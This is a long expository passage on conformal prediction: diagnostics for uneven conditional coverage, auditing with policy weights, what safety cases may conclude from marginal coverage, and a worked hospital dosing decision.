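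*Worst-slab coverage* is the lowest coverage found among slabs that contain at least a chosen share of the test episodes. A slab is the set of contexts between two parallel planes, such as all patients for whom age plus twice a kidney reading lies between two values. The analyst tries many directions for the planes to find a badly covered group.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third diagnostic, which trains a classifier to predict from the context whether the interval will contain the return. If coverage is 90 percent in every context, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting 90 percent, so one that reliably does better is evidence of uneven coverage.

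The authors call the improvement the *excess risk of the target coverage*, or ERT. Their recommended version uses only whether the classifier predicts coverage above or below 90 percent. Let Z be 1 if the interval contains the return and 0 if it misses. Each test episode contributes

- Z − 0.9 if the classifier predicts coverage above 90 percent;
- 0.9 − Z if it predicts coverage below 90 percent.

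The average of these values estimates how far per-context coverage typically is from 90 percent. Its expected value equals the true average distance if the classifier is perfect and is lower otherwise. To prevent overfitting, the analyst uses cross-validation, so that the classifier applied to each episode was not trained on it.

In the hospital with 90 percent steady and 10 percent frail patients, the constant-width intervals cover 98 percent of steady patients and 18 percent of frail ones. With a perfect classifier, the estimated average gap from 90 percent coverage is 0.9 × 0.080 + 0.1 × 0.717, or about 14 percentage points. If nothing in the records distinguishes frail from steady patients, the estimate is about zero, so a low value doesn't show that coverage is even.

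The analyst can also calculate the contributions from over-coverage and under-coverage separately. In this example, they are equal, at about 7 points each, because overall coverage is exactly 90 percent. Under-coverage usually matters more for safety.

Braun and colleagues compared the diagnostics in a simulation with eight features, only one of which affected the spread of the outcome. They tested constant-width intervals, which have uneven coverage, and ideal intervals, which have exactly 90 percent coverage in every context. The table gives the results for 1,500 test points.

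| Diagnostic | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average distance from 90% (points) | 9.8 | 0 |
| Classifier-based estimate (points) | 9.1 | −0.5 |
| Average distance across clusters (points) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |

Only the classifier clearly separated the two cases. With eight features, automatic clustering of similar contexts mixed well-covered and badly covered points. Worst-slab coverage detected the real problem but also indicated a serious one in the ideal intervals, and it was still unreliable with 50,000 test points. Diagnostics based on interval width also failed, because the badly covered intervals all had the same width.

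The choice of classifier made a large difference on eight real data sets. The best classifier recovered an average of 73 percent of the largest deviation any method found, across data sets and sample sizes. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered 69 percent, and clustering recovered 34 percent. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default.

They then used the diagnostic to compare conformal methods on 12 data sets, with ten runs each. Methods designed for per-context coverage came closest to it, but better per-context coverage often required larger prediction sets. None of these tests involved a change of policy.

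### Auditing before the new policy is in use

Before launch, the hospital has no episodes from the new policy. It can only estimate a group's coverage from old episodes with policy weights:

estimated coverage = (total weight of the group's episodes whose returns are in their intervals) / (total weight of the group's episodes).

The hospital needs a third set of records for this audit, separate from those used for training and calibration. It can adapt the classifier-based diagnostic in the same way, by multiplying each episode's contribution by its weight and dividing the sum by the total weight.

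If true coverage is 90 percent, the standard error of the estimate is roughly √(0.9 × 0.1/n), where n is the group's effective sample size. The standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 effective episodes and 9.5 points for 10. The next table applies this formula to a group that makes up 5 percent of patients in the six-dose example, where about 6.3 recorded episodes are needed for each effective one. The third column treats effective episodes as ordinary, equally weighted ones.

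| Effective episodes in the group | Standard error (points) | Chance that 80% coverage looks like 90% or more | Audit records needed for the whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 38% | about 1,270 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.6% | about 12,700 |

A small audit can still reveal an extreme failure. If the intervals cover only 18 percent of frail patients, ten effective episodes are almost certain to reveal the undercoverage. But even if the intervals contain all ten returns, true coverage could be as low as 74 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

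Adding records to an audit doesn't correct errors in the weights. In an earlier example, wrong weights left one group's upper bound with a true coverage of 86 percent. An audit with the same weights would estimate 90 percent, however many records it used, because it would repeat the error made in calibration.

### Measuring how little the records show

An audit should therefore also report how much evidence there is for each group. The effective sample size is a useful first measure, but it can be very misleading when the most relevant episodes are missing from the data.

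In the earlier example of kidney patients who receive a single dose, a long stay reveals the high dose and has weight 40, while a short stay has a weight of about 0.2. If 100 audit records include two long stays, those two hold 80 percent of the weight. If the intervals contain all the short stays, the estimated coverage is about 20, 60 or 100 percent, depending on whether they contain neither, one or both of the long stays.

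The old policy gave these patients the high dose only 2 percent of the time, so there is also a 13 percent chance that the 100 records include no high doses. In that case, every weight is 0.2, so the effective sample size is 100, the highest possible value. The estimated coverage is 100 percent, even though the audit contains no evidence about the treatment that most kidney patients will receive.

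The problem shows up in the average weight, which is 0.2 here. Exact weights average 1 over the old policy's episodes from any context, so the average in a large group should be close to 1. It also helps to report the share of the total weight held by the one or two most heavily weighted episodes, because a high share means that a few patients determine the estimate.

If there are few enough start states and possible returns, the analyst can count the training episodes for each combination. Foffano and colleagues prove that every estimated weight is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the rarest combination has at least

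(M − m)² / (2ε²) × ln(2K/δ)

training episodes. Here K is the number of combinations, and m and M are the smallest and largest possible products of the action-probability ratios. In the six-dose example M is about 17. With two kinds of patient and stays of 0 to 183 days, K is 368. Estimating every weight to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence would take about 135,000 training episodes in the rarest combination. This is a worst-case figure, but a combination with only two or three episodes clearly provides little evidence about its own weight.

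An analyst can use the ratios at each decision to estimate how quickly the evidence shrinks over long episodes. In the inventory tests, the new policies that differed most from the old one had an average squared ratio of about 1.22 per decision. If the analyst used the raw products of these ratios as weights, 1,000 episodes would be equivalent to about 18 after 20 days and less than one after 40. The actual policy weights can be much less extreme than the raw products, which may help explain why the intervals did better than expected from these numbers.

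A simpler measure is the number of a group's episodes kept by Zhang and colleagues' selection method. If none of the episodes kept for kidney patients includes a high dose, the shortage is obvious.

### Searching many groups

The more groups an analyst checks, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. Suppose there are 20 separate groups with 100 effective episodes each, and every group has a true coverage of exactly 90 percent. If the analyst flags any group with estimated coverage of 85 percent or less, each group has a 7 percent chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 78 percent.

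A stricter cutoff that flags only groups with estimated coverage of 80 percent or less keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent. But a group whose true coverage is 80 percent then has only a 54 percent chance of being flagged.

Worst-slab coverage has the same problem on a larger scale. It is the lowest coverage found among a huge number of overlapping groups, which is why it was 79 percent for intervals with perfect coverage. The analyst can instead search for the worst group in one half of the audit records and measure its coverage in the other half. This second estimate uses only half the data, but the search doesn't bias it. Cross-validation similarly protects the classifier-based diagnostic from this bias.

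### After launch

Once the new policy is in use, the hospital collects episodes that need no policy weights, so errors in the weights no longer affect the estimates, and 100 frail patients provide 100 episodes' worth of evidence. Monitoring can also reveal changes that an audit of old records could not anticipate, such as a new mix of patients.

A hospital can detect large failures quickly if it has chosen the right group to monitor. Suppose it decides in advance to raise an alarm if at least three of the first five frail patients have returns outside their intervals. The chance of a false alarm is under 1 percent if coverage is 90 percent, while the chance of an alarm is 95 percent if coverage is 18 percent, as with the constant-width intervals. Smaller failures take more patients to detect. The hospital needs about 70 frail patients, or 700 patients in total, to have an 80 percent chance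 of detecting a drop in coverage from 90 to 80 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If the hospital tests its accumulated results ten times at evenly spaced intervals, using an ordinary two-sided 5 percent test each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. Sequential tests use stricter cutoffs to keep that overall chance at 5 percent.

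The main drawback is that each episode lasts six months, so the first returns arrive six months after launch. If 20 patients start on the new rule each week, about 520 will have started before the hospital can check a single interval. A small pilot exposes fewer patients during that time, but it also provides fewer patients from each group. A pilot of 100 patients would probably include about ten frail ones, enough to notice 18 percent coverage but not to distinguish 80 percent from 90.

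## What may a safety case conclude from marginal coverage?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of railways, nuclear plants and aircraft write them. In its safety case for the new dosing rule, the hospital would name the harm it is worried about, state how often it will accept that harm, and explain why the evidence shows that the rule stays within that limit.

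A safety case may conclude from marginal coverage that at most 10 percent of future episodes will have returns outside their prediction intervals, on average over patients and calibration sets. This holds if future episodes come from the same process as the calibration episodes, or if exact policy weights correct for the difference. Any stronger claim needs a further premise.

| Stronger claim | Further premise |
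|---|---|
| The hospital's own fixed intervals miss at most 10% of the time | A PAC threshold, with a small accepted chance of a bad calibration set |
| At most 10% of patients exceed the 30-day limit | Every patient's upper bound is at most 30 days |
| The miss rate is at most 10% in each named group | Separate or joint calibration for the groups, with enough episodes in each |
| The miss rate is at most 10% for every user, or from the worst start state | Start states that recur often, or a correct assumption about how returns depend on context |
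| Violations are rarely severe | A known maximum cost, or calibration of a loss that grows with severity |
| The miss rate stays low when the mix of users changes | Known weights for the new mix, or a limit on how much more common any kind of user becomes |
| The miss rate is at most 10% among patients chosen by their intervals | Calibration that accounts for the choice |
| The miss rate stays low once the intervals influence the system | Calibration episodes from the system as deployed, or a limit on how much the errors can change |

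Some of these premises can hold partly. Suppose 5 percent of patients have upper bounds above 30 days. The other patients can exceed the 30-day limit only by exceeding their bounds, which happens in at most 10 percent of all episodes, so at most 15 percent of all patients can exceed the limit.

Similarly, if no kind of patient becomes more than r times as common as before, the overall miss rate is at most r times α. In the earlier example, the share of frail patients rose from 10 to 30 percent, so r is 3. With α at 10 percent, the limit on the miss rate is 30 percent, and the actual rate was 26 percent.

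### Conformal guarantees in control and robotics

Engineers who design controllers for cars and robots have used conformal intervals in their safety arguments. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) designed a controller that predicts where pedestrians will walk and keeps the robot out of a circle around each predicted position, with a radius set by conformal prediction. To limit failures to 5 percent of runs, the method divides the 5 percent equally between the steps. With 20 steps, each step has an allowed miss rate of 0.25 percent, and with 2,000 calibration runs the radius for a step is the 1,996th smallest prediction error.

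In a simulation with three pedestrians, the predictions made at the start stayed within their margins for the whole run in 498 of 500 tests (99.6 percent), well above the required 95 percent. Adding up the miss rates of the steps overestimates the chance that a run contains a miss, because several misses often occur in the same run.

The second test used a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians and 1,500 calibration runs. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs, which Lindemann and colleagues take as confirmation of their theorem. However, the system they tested did not meet all of the theorem's conditions. Each run had 60 planning steps, but to save data they divided the 5 percent failure allowance among only 30, so the same argument would limit failures over the full run only to 10 percent. They also used the smallest radius found at any time for each prediction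 distance, and let the controller relax the safety constraint when it could not find a plan.

The count of failures is still useful evidence. One failure in 100 independent runs gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 4.7 percent for scenes generated in the same way. This conclusion doesn't depend on the conformal theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the robot's movements don't change how pedestrians walk. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true of a car that drives cautiously, but acknowledge that a robot may change a pedestrian's path if it gets too close, which is when the prediction matters most.

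Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, simulate a robot that can't measure its own state exactly. It steers between round obstacles with a radius of 2, using noisy position readings and an estimate of its velocity. The score is the largest estimation error in a run. With 500 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 476th smallest score, which was 0.074. The controller stays farther from the obstacles to allow for an error of this size and for how it can grow between measurements.

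The paper states that the error bound is "marginal over exchangeable rollouts" (a rollout is a run), rather than conditional on a particular state or trajectory. The safety theorem built on this bound has the same limit. The paper reports that safety exceeded the promised 95 percent in the simulation, but doesn't give the observed rate.

A safety margin can also affect the errors used to calibrate it, because it changes how the robot moves. Jahanshahi and Chen recalibrate with runs from the complete system until the margin stabilizes. In their example, the control input doesn't affect the estimation error, so this problem doesn't arise. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) address the problem for teams of robots in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. They assume that a new margin can raise any run's score by at most M, and they add M to the threshold. Under this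 assumption, they prove calibration-conditional coverage for each class of robot, such as ground and aerial robots.

Their method also lets the user decide how many robots may fail in one mission. If the user requires four of five robots to stay within their error bounds, the same robot could fail in every mission without violating that requirement.

The highway experiment by Tabbara and colleagues shows what can go wrong without such a premise. Of the five safety controllers, the one with the largest conformal margin (2.37) had the most violations, and the one with the smallest (0.87) had the fewest. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the large margin made the car hand over control too early, in situations unlike those the safety controller had trained on. The samples were small, but an engineer can't assume that a more cautious setting makes a system safer.

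### The case for relying on an average

For some decision-makers, the average is what matters. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 independent episodes and pays a fixed amount for each miss. With 1,000 calibration episodes and no change of policy, it can expect about 1,000 misses, with a 95 percent chance of between roughly 800 and 1,200. The insurer doesn't need to know which episodes will be misses. The same is true of a company that runs thousands of delivery robots and pays for every late parcel.

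The guarantee also needs few assumptions. Fitting a normal distribution to the errors instead can produce far more misses than intended, even when the mean and variance are correct. In the population of 90 percent steady and 10 percent frail patients, the errors have an overall standard deviation of 3.3 days. A normal model would give a half-width of 9.3 days for 99.5 percent coverage, but the intervals would miss in 3.5 percent of episodes, seven times the intended 0.5 percent. Conformal calibration gives a half-width of 19.6 days, which achieves the intended rate.

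Other methods, such as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, can support claims about individual start states. Reachability analysis computes the states from which a controller can avoid failure under the worst disturbances. But it requires a correct model of how the system moves, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. An engineer with a complex robot may have to choose between a worst-case proof for a simplified model and an average measured on the real robot. The average is then arguably the better evidence, because it includes effects that the model leaves out.

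### Objections and replies

Unlike the insurer, a frail patient whose interval has 18 percent coverage gains nothing from the 98 percent coverage of steady patients' intervals, and alone bears the consequences of a long stay. Defenders of average guarantees can reply that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual without assumptions. Clinical trials also report averages, and a doctor always has to treat a patient as a member of some group.

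That reply justifies using an average, but not the average over all patients when the hospital knows that this one is frail. However, frail patients could do better under the new rule than under the old one even if their intervals were usually wrong, so the safety case also has to compare their outcomes under the two rules.

A related objection is that an average can hide poor coverage in groups nobody has checked. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) warn in *CLEAR* that coverage for individuals and subgroups can get much worse when the data change or the model has to extrapolate. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem with methods that estimate which states a system can reach by simulating many runs. These methods often bound the probability of the states they miss, but those states can still form a small region far from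 any state in the estimate.

Finding every such region can take an enormous number of runs. Suppose the distance between nearby runs can at most double, and the map must be accurate to within a tenth of the radius of the set of start states. For a 5 percent chance of error, Liu and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound of about 1.15 × 10ⁿ independent runs, where n is the number of state variables. This is 115 runs for two variables, about a million for six, and more than 11 billion for the ten variables in the highway task.

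An analyst can protect groups by calibrating for them, or protect all groups above a minimum size by using the stricter level αδ, but both methods widen some intervals. A region too rare for either method also adds little to average harm, as long as a failure there does limited harm and start states continue to occur by chance. The second condition fails if other hospitals start referring mainly patients of a rare kind.

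Critics also object to the word "guarantee". Lindemann and colleagues describe their controller as "provably safe", and *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same phrase. With a failure probability of 5 percent per run, a car that crosses 20 such intersections a day could come too close to a pedestrian once a day on average without contradicting the theorem. But a reader could easily take "provably safe" to mean that collisions won't happen.

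Lindemann and colleagues state in both the theorem and the abstract that safety holds with a chosen probability, so the claim is accurate for a careful reader. An engineer can also choose a lower failure probability, but a finite threshold for a failure rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration runs, or about 20 million if the method divides the rate between 20 steps. At that level, the safety case also needs evidence from physics and engineering, including the kind of model that conformal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. Stating the failure rate, the population and the premises is clearer than calling a system "provably safe".

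### Taking severity into account

Marginal coverage treats a stay one day above its bound the same as a stay 100 days above it, although an insurer or a patient would not. *Conformal risk control* replaces the count of misses with a loss that the analyst chooses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, require a setting λ that makes the intervals or decisions more cautious as it rises, and a loss that never increases with λ. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss of calibration episode i and B the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

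[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss of a new episode is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

To see why it works, suppose we knew the new episode's loss at every setting and chose the smallest λ for which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. This choice doesn't depend on the order of the episodes, which are exchangeable, so the new one's expected loss would be at most α. We don't know the new loss, so the formula uses B, the largest possible loss, in its place. This can only make λ more cautious, which can't increase the loss. The argument also assumes that the most cautious setting keeps every episode's loss at or below α.

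The hospital could define the loss as the number of days by which a stay exceeds the patient's upper bound f̂(x) + λ. The largest possible loss is 183 days. If the hospital accepts an average excess of half a day per patient, 183/(n + 1) must be at most 0.5, so it needs at least n = 365 calibration episodes.

In the earlier population, a tenth of patients have an even chance of a serious bleed. Suppose that a bleed always means a 70-day stay, and that the model predicts 10 days for everyone, which is within 2 days of every ordinary stay. A 90 percent upper bound is then at most 12 days. Stays with a bleed exceed it by at least 58 days, an average excess of at least 2.9 days across all patients. To reduce that average to half a day, conformal risk control raises everyone's bound to about 60 days (with a large calibration set).

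The result takes severity into account, but the guarantee is still an average. All of the remaining excess falls on the tenth of patients who are at risk, for whom it averages 5 days. In general, if the loss is never negative, a group that makes up a share p of the population can have an average loss of up to α/p.

An experiment on marking polyps in images of the gut illustrates the same limit. The loss was the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the marking missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10 percent, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A method could also meet this target by missing the whole polyp in a tenth of images and marking all the others perfectly.

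This kind of guarantee also averages over the calibration data, which is why *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) calls it *marginal risk control*. Related methods instead give a PAC-style guarantee, which limits the risk with high probability over calibration sets.

If the hospital knows the policy weights and they have an upper limit, it can multiply each loss by its weight. In the six-dose example, the largest possible weight is about 17, so B rises from 183 to about 3,070 days, and the hospital needs at least 6,140 calibration episodes.

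The choice of loss also determines what a safety case can conclude about decisions. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) applies risk control to checks of radiotherapy plans. The loss is 1 if the predicted lower bound for a plan's quality measure is above 95 but the true value is below 95, and 0 otherwise. This limits wrongly approved plans as a share of all plans. If the limit α is 5 percent and the check approves half of the plans, up to 10 percent of the approved plans could have a true value below 95. The same problem arises with any selection based on an interval.

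The requirement that caution never increases the loss is easy to overlook, but without it the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show in the risk-control paper. The highway controllers suggest how this might happen in practice. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which uses risk control to build controllers from ordinary-language requirements, also states the condition on the most cautious setting. A hospital can meet that condition by treating nobody with the new rule, but a car on a highway may have no setting that is safe in every situation.

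Researchers have started to relax the first requirement. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses the setting to control a policy's actions. The expected loss then need not fall as the setting rises, and the paper develops separate theory for this case. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for more general losses and for several settings at once. One application corrects predictions of reoffending across overlapping race and sex groups.

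### What official texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a figure for average performance. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where appropriate, its performance for the specific persons or groups on whom it is meant to be used. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give both the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for such groups. Neither provision sets a minimum coverage level or requires a guarantee for each individual.

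These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the second category includes medical devices.

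Medical device regulators make similar requests. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of good machine learning practice, including that users should get information on a model's performance for appropriate subgroups. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software also recommends testing by subgroup. Both documents are recommendations and do not bind manufacturers. A hospital that reported only 90 percent marginal coverage would not show how well the model performs for each subgroup.

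### Deciding on the new dosing rule

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 unused records from a period when it chose every dose by a lottery with known odds. It names three groups in advance: steady patients, frail patients, and patients with failing kidneys. It will use the new rule in a group only if the share of patients who would exceed 30 days is at most 10 percent and no higher than under the old rule. It accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that any group meets the 10 percent limit, and divides that chance equally among the three groups.

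The limit is the same for everyone, so the hospital can count violations directly and doesn't need an interval for each patient. It uses rejection sampling within each group to get episodes that follow the new rule. With the earlier dose probabilities of 50 percent for steady patients and 80 percent for frail patients, this keeps about 1 in 17 of their episodes.

| Group | Recorded episodes | Over 30 days, old rule | Episodes kept | Over 30 days, new rule | Upper confidence limit, new rule |
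|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8,000 | 4% | 480 | 6 (1.3%) | 2.8% |
| Frail | 1,000 | 14% | 60 | 11 (18%) | 32% |
| Failing kidneys | 1,000 | 12% | 0 | unknown | 100% |

A valid marginal upper bound below 30 days for every patient would not justify **deploying the new rule for all patients**, because it would only limit violations to 10 percent overall. If the observed rates for steady and frail patients are correct, those two groups contribute 2.8 percentage points. The overall rate would then stay within 10 percent even if 7 in 10 kidney patients exceeded the limit. The hospital has no evidence against this possibility, because its records cover almost none of the treatment that kidney patients would receive. The new rule would raise their monthly chance of the high dose from 2 to 80 percent, so about 90 percent of them would get at least four high doses. The expected number of such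 episodes among the 1,000 records is 0.002.

The safety case could support deployment for steady patients, who meet both requirements. The upper confidence limit on their violation rate is 2.8 percent, which is below both 10 percent and the old rate of 4 percent. If the mix of steady patients changes but no kind becomes more than three times as common, the violation rate stays below 8.5 percent. The hospital would still have to check that doctors classify patients as steady in the same way as before.

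The evidence doesn't yet support adopting the new rule for frail patients or kidney patients. The result for frail patients is harder to interpret because they exceed the 10 percent limit under the old rule too, so the comparison between the rules matters more than the limit. Their violation rate is 14 percent under the old rule, and the 95 percent confidence interval under the new rule runs from roughly 10 to 30 percent, so the new rule could be better or worse for them. A small randomized trial with close monitoring would be a reasonable next step for frail patients. For kidney patients, doctors would first need clinical evidence that repeated high doses are safe enough to try.

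Based on these figures, the hospital should use the new rule only for steady patients. In its safety case, it can claim with about 98 percent confidence that at most 2.8 percent of them will exceed 30 days, if future steady patients resemble the recorded ones. It can't claim that this bound applies to each steady patient, because if a twentieth of them share an unrecognized condition, more than half of that subgroup could exceed 30 days while the overall rate stays within 2.8 percent.
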